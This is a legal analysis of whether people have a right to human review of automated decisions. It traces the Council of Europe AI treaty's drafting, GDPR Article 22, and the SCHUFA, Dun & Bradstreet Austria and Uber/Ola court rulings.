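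The secretariat collected objections to the draft from opposite directions in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan listed Article 7(2) among provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and doubted that states could implement them. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, thought the draft allowed too many restrictions. It believed the drafters had copied the list of aims from the right to private life. Human review also serves the rights to an effective remedy and access to a court, which states may not restrict in the same way, so the Commission wanted Article 8 to apply only to the right to private life. It did not propose a ban on machine-only decisions.

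The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) kept the right but narrowed it. Human review now applied to decisions affecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and the draft no longer mentioned legal rights and interests. Nobody has a human right to a loan, so the applicant might have had to show that the refusal involved, for example, discrimination or a breach of her privacy. States could restrict the right for any "legitimate public interest" if the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

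Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), which the chair prepared after the committee's first reading, no longer included the right. Amoroso found that it kept only an option of dealing with a human where appropriate. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December, after the second reading, dropped this option too. It only recognised the "importance of human review/oversight", in brackets, and the final reading removed those words.

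Some people inside the organisation tried to reverse the decision. In March 2024 the Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard, and in April the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, voted unanimously to ask for a reference to human review. The Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, adopted the treaty in May without that reference.

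The treaty, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, therefore contains no "right to human review" (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 15(1) instead requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with applicable international and domestic law, where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights".

It is hard to establish who wanted the change, because the drafting group met behind closed doors. Amoroso cites press reports that observer states pressed for weaker wording, above all the United States, which reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement. Critics thought the Council of Europe had weakened the treaty to win signatures from outside Europe. Japan's written comment is firmer evidence because it names the provision, but it records the doubts of only one observer. The observers had no vote in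 the Committee of Ministers, so the member states share responsibility for the deletion.

### What the final text requires

Article 8 obliges states to have transparency and oversight requirements "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Oversight here means much more than a person checking a decision. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives audits, certification, ethical guidelines, regulators and public consultations as examples in paragraphs 63 to 65. Paragraph 65 encourages states to ensure that AI systems have effective oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight", but gives nobody a right to have a decision reviewed.

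Paragraph 103, which explains Article 15, covers human review. Where an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it is made. The reviewers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The paragraph does not mention time, which a reviewer needs as much as authority. A state could follow this advice and still let software refuse a loan applicant before a person looks at her case.

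The treaty is more specific about information. Under Article 14, people affected must be able to learn enough to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system", and to complain to a competent authority. The zero draft's test of substantial influence has survived, but meeting it now entitles people to information instead of human review. States may decide what counts as substantial, and which effects on human rights are significant enough for Articles 14 and 15 to apply. A complaint would presumably reach a human official eventually, but that official might only be able to rule on whether the lender broke the law, with no power to reconsider the loan.

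Under Article 1(2), states must adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm, so the whole scheme depends on context. The drafters also said they intended to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones, so the treaty is not evidence that states have recognised a separate right to a human decision.

### Whether the requirement can be read back in

Amoroso asks whether the treaty might still require human oversight. His answer, based on the wording alone, is a "plain and resounding 'no'". He then looks for the requirement in the explanatory report and in human rights law more generally.

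The weight of the explanatory report depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states and courts interpret treaties. Under Article 31 of that convention, they must read a treaty's words in context, and some commentators count explanatory reports as part of the context when government experts wrote them and no state objected. This report seems to meet those conditions, but its opening lines state that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation". Amoroso therefore places it under Article 32, among the supplementary materials that may help when a text is unclear. Article 15 of the AI treaty is unclear because it does not identify the guarantees it requires, and the report's only example is human oversight. Yet the report uses the word "should", and Amoroso concludes that human oversight is the preferred way to comply with Article 15 but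 not a mandatory one.

This part of his analysis is convincing, and the drafting history supports it. Preparatory work also falls under Article 32, and a government accused of breaching Article 15 could point out that the negotiators removed a right to human review from the draft. The deletion does not prove that they thought human review unimportant, since they may have wanted each state to choose its own safeguards. But that aim would also count against a duty to provide human review.

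His second argument rests on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, so it does not depend on the treaty containing the duty. The Court has long held that states must act to protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. These duties to act, called positive obligations, include regulating foreseeable dangers such as hazardous industry. Amoroso argues that AI systems which decide about people's rights are also a foreseeable danger, because they do not understand what they process and so make strange errors. He concludes that states must require human oversight, since a person can catch many of these errors and no technical check can replace that person. He makes the same case in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (2026).

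This argument still holds after the deletion because Article 21 of the treaty leaves existing human rights obligations untouched. Removing a sentence from a draft could not cancel a duty that states already had under the European Convention on Human Rights.

It is hard to show that states had this duty. Amoroso extends to AI a doctrine that, as he acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied to industrial and environmental risks, and he cites no judgment that applies it to AI. States usually have some choice in how they protect a right. The explanatory report describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". A government that accepts it must prevent wrongful refusals of benefits could choose to do so with better data, testing and a right of appeal to a court. Amoroso also draws support from the treaty's article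 on risk management, which he reads as requiring states to address harmful effects adequately, but the article only calls for measures that "seek to ensure" this.

His argument then depends largely on his factual claim that people prevent most of these errors and that nothing else could. Machines and people fail in different ways, which is a reason to expect human review to help, but it does not show how often reviewers notice a mistake. Amoroso himself cites research in which pressure at work discouraged people from challenging an AI system's output. He therefore wants reviewers to understand how the system tends to fail, to have the power to override it while it is running, and to work for an organisation that does not punish them for doing so. He also limits his claim about technical substitutes to the present and the foreseeable future.

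Even if a court accepted every step, the duty would depend on risk and would lapse if another safeguard worked better, so it would not be an absolute right.

Courts might also draw on the treaty when they develop other human rights. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article on the treaty's obligations, argues that principles such as dignity, oversight and accountability can guide that development. The oversight principle that courts would be using is tied to "specific contexts and risks".

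### The right to have one's views considered

The Council of Europe already had a more definite rule in its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, as modernised by a 2018 protocol and now known as Convention 108+. Article 9(1)(a) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken into consideration. Article 9(2) removes the right where a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

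Article 9 would help fewer people than the zero draft would have. An applicant could not use it if a loan officer had genuinely considered the refusal, however much the score had influenced the officer. It also protects something slightly different, because a lender that decides by software complies if it takes account of what the applicant has to say. The article does not expressly require a human to read her letter, although the drafters probably had that in mind, so a lender might argue that a language model is enough. The right is therefore closest to the argument about being heard, and gives little to someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all.

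Article 11 of the AI treaty requires states to protect personal data, including through applicable international law, and the Council of Europe names Convention 108+ as an example. A state bound by Article 9 of Convention 108+ would thus have to keep that right effective when it uses AI, while a state outside the convention would take on no such duty by joining the AI treaty. The explanatory report on the 2018 protocol also carries more weight than the one on the AI treaty because, as Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it, which made it part of the context for interpreting the convention.

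### Security, defence and private companies

The AI treaty excludes matters of national defence entirely. The Council of Europe took this exclusion from its founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. The International Commission of Jurists had asked for the exclusion to be removed, arguing that human rights also apply in war, as the European Convention's rules on wartime derogation confirm.

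The exclusion for national security was added after the zero draft, which had listed security as one of the aims for which a state could restrict human review, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate. Under Article 3(2) of the final text, a state need not apply the treaty at all to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law, and the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But an intelligence service that uses software to put people on a watch list would not have to offer them the treaty's guarantees.

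The treaty covers private companies more loosely than public authorities. Each state must address the risks companies create, and must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The loan applicant's position against a private bank could therefore differ between countries that have joined the treaty.

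These exclusions make it very hard to cite the treaty as evidence that states accept an unconditional right to human review. The ban on torture, which is unconditional, binds armies, intelligence services and police alike. In drafting this treaty, governments first made human review subject to restrictions, then deleted it, and left themselves free to exclude national security from the remaining provisions. The exclusions do not prove that states think it acceptable for machines to decide anything in the excluded areas, because other human rights treaties continue to apply there.

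Few states have committed themselves even to the weaker wording. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. They included the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, whose signatures that wording was reportedly meant to secure. The only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect more than three months after those conditions are met, so it cannot be in force before February 2027.

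## GDPR Article 22: a right with three exceptions

EU law contains a similar right that is older and stronger than the one negotiators removed from the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts serious decisions made by software alone, and it binds both private companies and public authorities in every member state. The right is far from absolute, because any of three exceptions can lift the restriction.

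### From a French statute to the GDPR

The idea behind Article 22 goes back to France's data protection law of 1978. According to *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), that law prohibited courts, public authorities and private bodies from making automated decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour and defining their profile or personality. People could also find out and challenge the information and reasoning that the software had used.

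In 1990 the European Commission proposed an EU version. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes the Commission's reason, that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. The Commission feared that powerful institutions would judge a person by her "data shadow", the profile they had built from records about her, and that she would lose any influence over the result. In 1992 it added the worry that software produces results that look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

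A ban on machine-only decisions does little to stop officials from deferring to software, because an official who defers is still a person making a decision. The EU nevertheless limited Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The rule was included at France's insistence, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). It covered processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

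Each member state had to write Article 15 of the directive, on automated decisions, into its own law, and they did so differently. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited such decisions, Sweden and the United Kingdom let people opt out of them, and Italy combined the two approaches. Few cases followed. In one, France's Cour de Cassation held in 1998 that Article 15 did not cover a computer comparison of a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. The comparison was used as evidence in a criminal case, but it did not define the defendant's profile or personality.

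The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. During negotiations, the Commission proposed a rule on measures based on profiling, and the European Parliament turned this into a right to object to profiling. The Council, which represents member governments, then returned the focus to automated decisions. The final text added explicit consent as a third exception. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna read the final text as also covering decisions that involve no profiling, though some scholars dispute this.

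This time, lawmakers gave few reasons for the right. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions errors and discrimination, but Thouvenin and colleagues call the purposes of Article 22 "opaque". The purpose matters when the text is unclear, because an accurate machine might be allowed to decide if the rule is meant to prevent errors, but might not be if it is meant to protect dignity.

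### The parts of the article

Article 22(1) applies only when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and either has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Article 22(2) then lifts the rule in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
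- she has given explicit consent

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) guarantees the person affected at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The basic rule calls for a human to be involved in the decision, but under these two exceptions a human reviews it only on request. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnic origin or religion.

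### One job rejection, step by step

Suppose a haulage company advertises for dispatchers and receives 20,000 applications. Its software scores every CV and emails 19,000 rejections the same night. It rejects one man with ten years' experience because it misread the dates of his last job.

The company may first argue that its software made no decision. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a decision as a resolution about a person that is formal enough to be distinguished from the steps that prepare or support it. The rejection email seems to fit that description. But if the software only ranked the applicants and recruiters read the top 200, the company could argue that the ranking merely prepared the recruiters' choice. Yet the ranking determined the outcome for the man in 9,000th place, because no recruiter read his application. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem with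 credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

A company can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which Europe's data protection regulators revised in February 2018, try to prevent companies from faking this by requiring that human involvement be meaningful. Routinely confirming what the software proposes does not count. A recruiter needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

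However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts had sometimes accepted quite limited human involvement. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that Article 22 did not cover a digital questionnaire that assessed the psychological state of people applying for gun licences, because the licensing decisions were not solely automated. If a company's decisions are not considered solely automated, it needs no exception and escapes both the safeguards and the specific duty to explain the software's logic. Applicants can hardly check whether a human was involved because, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, they have no right to know.

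The company would find it much harder to argue that the rejection was too trivial for Article 22 to apply. The man had no legal right to the job, but recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a significant effect, and the guidelines include decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity. The company would have a stronger argument if it had used targeted advertising to keep people like him from seeing the vacancy. The regulators think that targeted advertising usually has no similarly significant effect, although it may if it involves intrusive tracking or exploits people's vulnerabilities.

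If all three conditions are met, the company needs an exception, such as that the decision is necessary for entering into a contract. The guidelines suggest this may apply when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and finds it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without automated sifting. But at three minutes each, reading 20,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for six recruiters, which is expensive but not impossible. The guidelines also say that automation is not "necessary" if other effective and less intrusive means exist, and it is unclear how much an employer must spend on those means.

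Regulators disagree on this point. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg considered that applicants must give prior consent to the use of software that analyses their CVs and cover letters and rejects applicants. Britain's regulator was more lenient about contracts in general, accepting automation that is a targeted and reasonable way of meeting contractual obligations.

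Consent must be explicit, informed and freely given, so adding a box to the application form may not be enough. In 2021 Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation ruled on a platform that gave people a "reputational rating" based on documents they had uploaded. It held that uploading them was not valid consent if people did not know how the algorithm worked. A job applicant who expects to be rejected for refusing consent is not choosing freely. To give applicants a free choice, the company would have to offer human review to those who refuse. That would weaken any claim that automation was necessary but not defeat it, because reading fifty applications by hand does not show that the company could read all 20,000.

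The exception for decisions authorised by law will rarely help a private employer unless a parliament passes a law that allows such decisions. It matters more to public bodies. For example, Estonia's unemployment insurance fund may grant or refuse benefits entirely by machine, but it must tell applicants that the decision was automated, and they can be heard and ask for an internal review. Article 22(3) does not apply to this exception, so the authorising law has to include its own safeguards. The regulators believe these should include at least the three in Article 22(3).

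If the software used sensitive data, such as the applicant's trade union membership or a past illness, the contract exception would no longer be enough. The company would need his explicit consent, or a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest. Leaving such details out of the form may not solve the problem, because software can infer them, and the regulators treat inferred details as sensitive too. The guidelines cite research in which Facebook "likes", combined with limited survey data, predicted men's sexual orientation correctly 88 per cent of the time.

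The restriction on solely automated decisions with serious effects is not absolute, even for children. According to recital 71, such decisions should not concern a child, but Article 22 does not repeat this. The Article 29 Working Party therefore did not read the recital as "an absolute prohibition", but it advised companies generally not to rely on the exceptions when making such decisions about children.

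If the contract exception does apply to the haulage company, the rejected man can ask for a recruiter, who should reassess his whole application, including the corrected dates. This would probably fix the mistake, but only if he knows that he can ask and the job is still open. His right to an explanation is less secure, because it appears in recital 71 and not in the article, and recitals are not binding. Companies do not always provide even the basic safeguards. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, including failing to give its riders a proper way to challenge automated decisions about their work.

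Even when Article 22 does not apply, an employer must follow the rest of the GDPR. The man could demand that it correct his dates, for example. In 2020 Norway's regulator announced that it intended to order the International Baccalaureate to correct grades that were based partly on the past results of students' schools. The regulator relied on the GDPR's general requirements of fairness, accuracy and transparency. Such rules can protect people from bad decisions, but they do not require a human to be the one who decides.

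### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) forbids decisions made solely by machines or lets people refuse them. The difference matters most for people who never learn that a machine made the decision, because they wouldn't know to refuse it.

Suppose the haulage company qualified for none of the exceptions and told applicants nothing about its software. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, each of the 19,000 rejections the company sent that night was a breach, and a regulator can fine it even if nobody complains or can show harm. If Article 22(1) is a right that people must invoke, sending the rejections did not breach it. The company still breached a separate duty to tell applicants about the automated decision, but applicants who do not know about the software cannot invoke the right.

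In their guidelines, the regulators read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. They reason that recital 71 lists the cases in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The consent exception also supports this reading. If the rule applied only when people objected, anyone happy with an automated decision could choose not to object, and nobody would need to ask for consent.

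Thouvenin and colleagues read Article 22 as a right rather than a prohibition, although they acknowledge that most scholars, as well as one Austrian and two Dutch courts, had read it as a prohibition. They also concede that the consent exception is a "powerful argument" against them. In support, they note that the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions all use the word "right", and that the article is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights. The EU's parallel directive on police data, adopted at the same time, expressly requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions, so lawmakers could have written a prohibition into Article 22 if they had wanted one.

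Thouvenin and colleagues' best argument against reading Article 22 as a prohibition is based on the duty to inform. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", and it would be odd to require notice of something illegal. But the phrase may just identify a type of decision, including those that an exception makes lawful. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that the law should then have referred to the exceptions in Article 22(2), and that anyone who has validly consented already knows about the automation. That makes the drafting clumsy, but under a prohibition the duty would still be useful to applicants whom a company automatically rejects under the contract exception.

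They give most weight to the AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. Since the Act would allow almost all uses of AI, they think it would make little sense for the GDPR to prohibit automated decisions. This argument is less convincing, because a law that lets a company sell recruitment software does not settle whether an employer may leave rejections entirely to that software.

Thouvenin and colleagues also argue that a right to object respects people's dignity better, because it lets them choose between a human and a machine. This answers the complaint that a right people cannot waive overrides the choice of those who prefer the machine. But their argument depends on people being informed, so it does not apply to anyone who isn't.

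Their reading also has the awkward consequence that it would hardly matter whether an exception applied. An employer not covered by an exception would have to provide a human decision to any applicant who objected, which is almost the same as the human intervention that an employer relying on contract or consent must already provide to any applicant who asks.

In its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice settled the dispute by treating Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Someone still has to discover a breach, so an applicant who never learns about the software benefits only if a regulator inspects the company or somebody else reports it.

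### What the EU Charter adds

Article 22 is part of an ordinary EU regulation, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no equivalent. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reproduces Article 8 of the Charter, which protects personal data. Article 8 requires organisations to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. It also gives people the right to see and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance. It does not mention automated decisions or a right to have a human decide.

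Hoofnagle and colleagues say the GDPR carries out constitutional commitments and expresses "a clear policy preference for human-in-the-loop systems". A policy preference in a regulation does not have constitutional rank, even if the regulation as a whole serves a Charter right. The EU can amend Article 22 through the ordinary legislative procedure, and the Commission proposed doing so in 2025.

A court could try to derive a right to a human decision from the requirement in Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that data be processed fairly. Any such right would probably be qualified, because the same sentence accepts consent and legal authorisation as grounds for processing, and these are also two of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Abolishing every safeguard against automated decisions might still violate the fairness requirement, but narrowing one of them would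 be much easier to defend.

The regulation is more useful to the rejected job applicant than the Charter because Article 22 binds the haulage company directly. As Thouvenin and colleagues note, the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law.

### The "second-class right" and the case for accountability

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that Article 22 has become an "unenforceable second-class right", like Article 15 of the 1995 directive before it. Maja Brkan had earlier compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because of its large holes. For example, the company that rejected the job applicant could plausibly avoid the rule by calling the score a recommendation, adding a recruiter or pointing to the number of applications.

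Article 22 can be enforced, but it was often avoided and seldom decisive. The Foodinho fine shows that a regulator can apply it against a company. By April 2022 Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had gathered more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions, but many of the cases were decided on other parts of the GDPR.

Lazcoz and de Hert want human intervention to depend more on organisations arranging and justifying it than on each applicant claiming it. Article 5(2) of the GDPR already requires controllers to comply with the regulation's principles and to be able to prove that they do. The main tool would be the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing begins. An assessment is required for systematic and extensive evaluations of people that lead to serious decisions, even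 if those decisions are only partly automated. The haulage company therefore could not avoid the assessment by adding a recruiter to the process.

In the assessment, the company would record who intervenes, at what stage and with what authority, and would then have to keep checking whether the intervention works. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that nobody can detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, from a single decision. Suppose a recruiter overturns only 10 of 2,000 proposed rejections, or 0.5 per cent. That could mean that the software is very good or that the recruiter does not read the files. The company could ask a second recruiter to judge 200 of the same applications without seeing the scores. If she would interview 30 of them, or 15 per cent, the first recruiter is probably approving rejections out of habit.

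The company would then have to redesign the process. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that if no redesign made the recruiter's role meaningful, the decisions would count as solely automated and be unlawful unless an exception applied. Their proposal therefore depends on the prohibition in Article 22(1), which gives the company a reason to take the assessment seriously. Within that limit, the proposal lets the company choose the type and degree of human involvement, so it fits the view that oversight should depend on context.

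This approach deals well with the token reviewer, whom an individual applicant has almost no way to expose. Its weakness is that the company assesses itself. The company has to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", and the GDPR does not require it to publish the result. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that impact assessments are not a complete solution. A good one might reveal that the software misreads dates in hundreds of CVs, but it would not entitle the rejected man to have anyone look at his application again.

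## Credit scores and Uber drivers: Article 22 in court

The EU's highest court first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters noted in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Until then, a firm that computed scores could argue that the restriction on machine-only decisions didn't apply to it because its customers made the decisions, while a firm that made decisions could argue that an employee had looked at them first. Judges have since rejected both arguments, though only on the facts of particular cases.

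### When a score is itself a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

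OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score already came under Article 22. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

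The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the logic of the score, because it had made no decision. The lender might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If an employee of the lender also signed the refusal, the lender could argue that its own decision was not solely automated. If that argument succeeded, neither company would have to explain to OQ the calculation that led to her being refused a loan.

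The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. For the last condition, a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. They concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it has made an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

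The weakest step is the first, treating a SCHUFA score as a decision, since a score alone is not a refusal of credit. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, found this element less clear than the others and observed that the CJEU settled it with the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the court inferred from the size of the effect that there was a decision. But the judges rejected a narrower reading of "decision" partly because it would have let any two companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

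An agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sends the same low score to a bank and to a furniture shop that sells on credit. The bank refuses 97 of every 100 people with that score, while the shop looks at their payslips and accepts half of them. The agency has made an automated decision about the bank's customers and probably not about the shop's, although its software did the same thing for both. The judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the agency's scoring counts as an automated decision.

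The ruling would help the woman who applied for €8,000 if her lender had bought the score from an agency and a loan officer had signed the refusal. She could demand an explanation from the agency and, if the agency relied on an exception, a human review. The agency's reviewer could remove a debt that belonged to someone else and recalculate the score. However, the reviewer could not give her the loan, so she would have to persuade the lender to reconsider.

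The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. That court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and doubted that it was adequate because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU also held that any national law permitting automated decisions, in credit or elsewhere, must include at least the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires for decisions based on contract or consent, as regulators had already advised. A parliament that uses this exception can therefore let software decide first, but must let those affected take the decision to a person afterwards.

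### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more, and lost in October 2019.

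CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. The agency had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it told her nothing more after the ruling. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's order, decided that this was enough. When she challenged that decision, Vienna's administrative court found clear signs that the agency's information was untrue. The score the agency had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, but it had actually profiled her as unable to afford €10 a month.

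In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The court based this right on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", rather than relying on the non-binding recital 71 alone. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

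The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied", and it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of six months. She could then correct a wrong moving date, or object that how long she has lived there has little to do with paying a phone bill.

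A short explanation is also easier to fake than a formula. The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth. An ordinary customer could do little with such a list, and it would contain other people's data.

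The CJEU ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure in camera, meaning behind closed doors. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the agency had relied on an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, as Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reported.

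The right to an explanation is therefore also qualified. The judgment quotes recital 4 of the GDPR, under which the protection of personal data "is not an absolute right" and has to be balanced against other rights. It also quotes Article 23, which lets legislators restrict several GDPR rights, including those in Article 22, on conditions much like those the EU Charter sets for limiting rights. But a legislator may not settle the balance in advance for every case, as Austria had done in favour of companies.

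Companies do not have this duty to explain if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they have a strong reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role. Judges in Amsterdam had to decide how much to believe a company's account of that role.

### The risk team in Kraków

Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought three cases in Amsterdam against Uber and a smaller competitor, Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported them. In March 2021 they won part of the case against Ola. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22. But the drivers whose accounts Uber had closed lost at this stage, because the judges accepted that people had been involved in the closures.

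The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them a large part of their income. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that one or more members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand.

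The judges ruled that the decisions were solely automated because Uber had not shown that the risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. The company could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

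This is a sensible test of human involvement. Only Uber knew what happened in Kraków, so the drivers could not have met a requirement to prove that nobody had properly read their files. The test also covers results, because a written procedure that gives reviewers authority is weak evidence of human involvement if the company cannot name a case in which they used it.

A review may be meaningful even without a conversation. A company's records might show, for example, that its staff dismissed 300 of 2,000 fraud alerts after checking each one against the driver's route, and a court could well accept that as meaningful. Other judges have asked for less, such as the court in The Hague that accepted limited human involvement in decisions on gun licences. The Amsterdam ruling shows what can happen when a court asks for evidence, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

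The other two judgments concerned systems that manage drivers' daily work. According to WageIndicator, these included Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, upfront prices and calculation of average ratings, and Ola's "fraud probability score", "earning profile" and allocation of journeys. The court ordered both companies to tell drivers more about how automated decisions affected them, according to International Employment Lawyer's *Uber and Ola lose digital rights claims*. It also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand those decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The CJEU took a similar approach to trade secrets two years later.

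Like CK, the drivers then had trouble getting what they had won. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order concerning two drivers, and made it pay them €584,000 in penalties. A further €4,000 would accrue for each additional day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The drivers could continue their case because a court had set penalties for delay, and because they had a union and a specialist lawyer.

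### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, made a separate complaint about Uber to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation and the CNIL cooperated.

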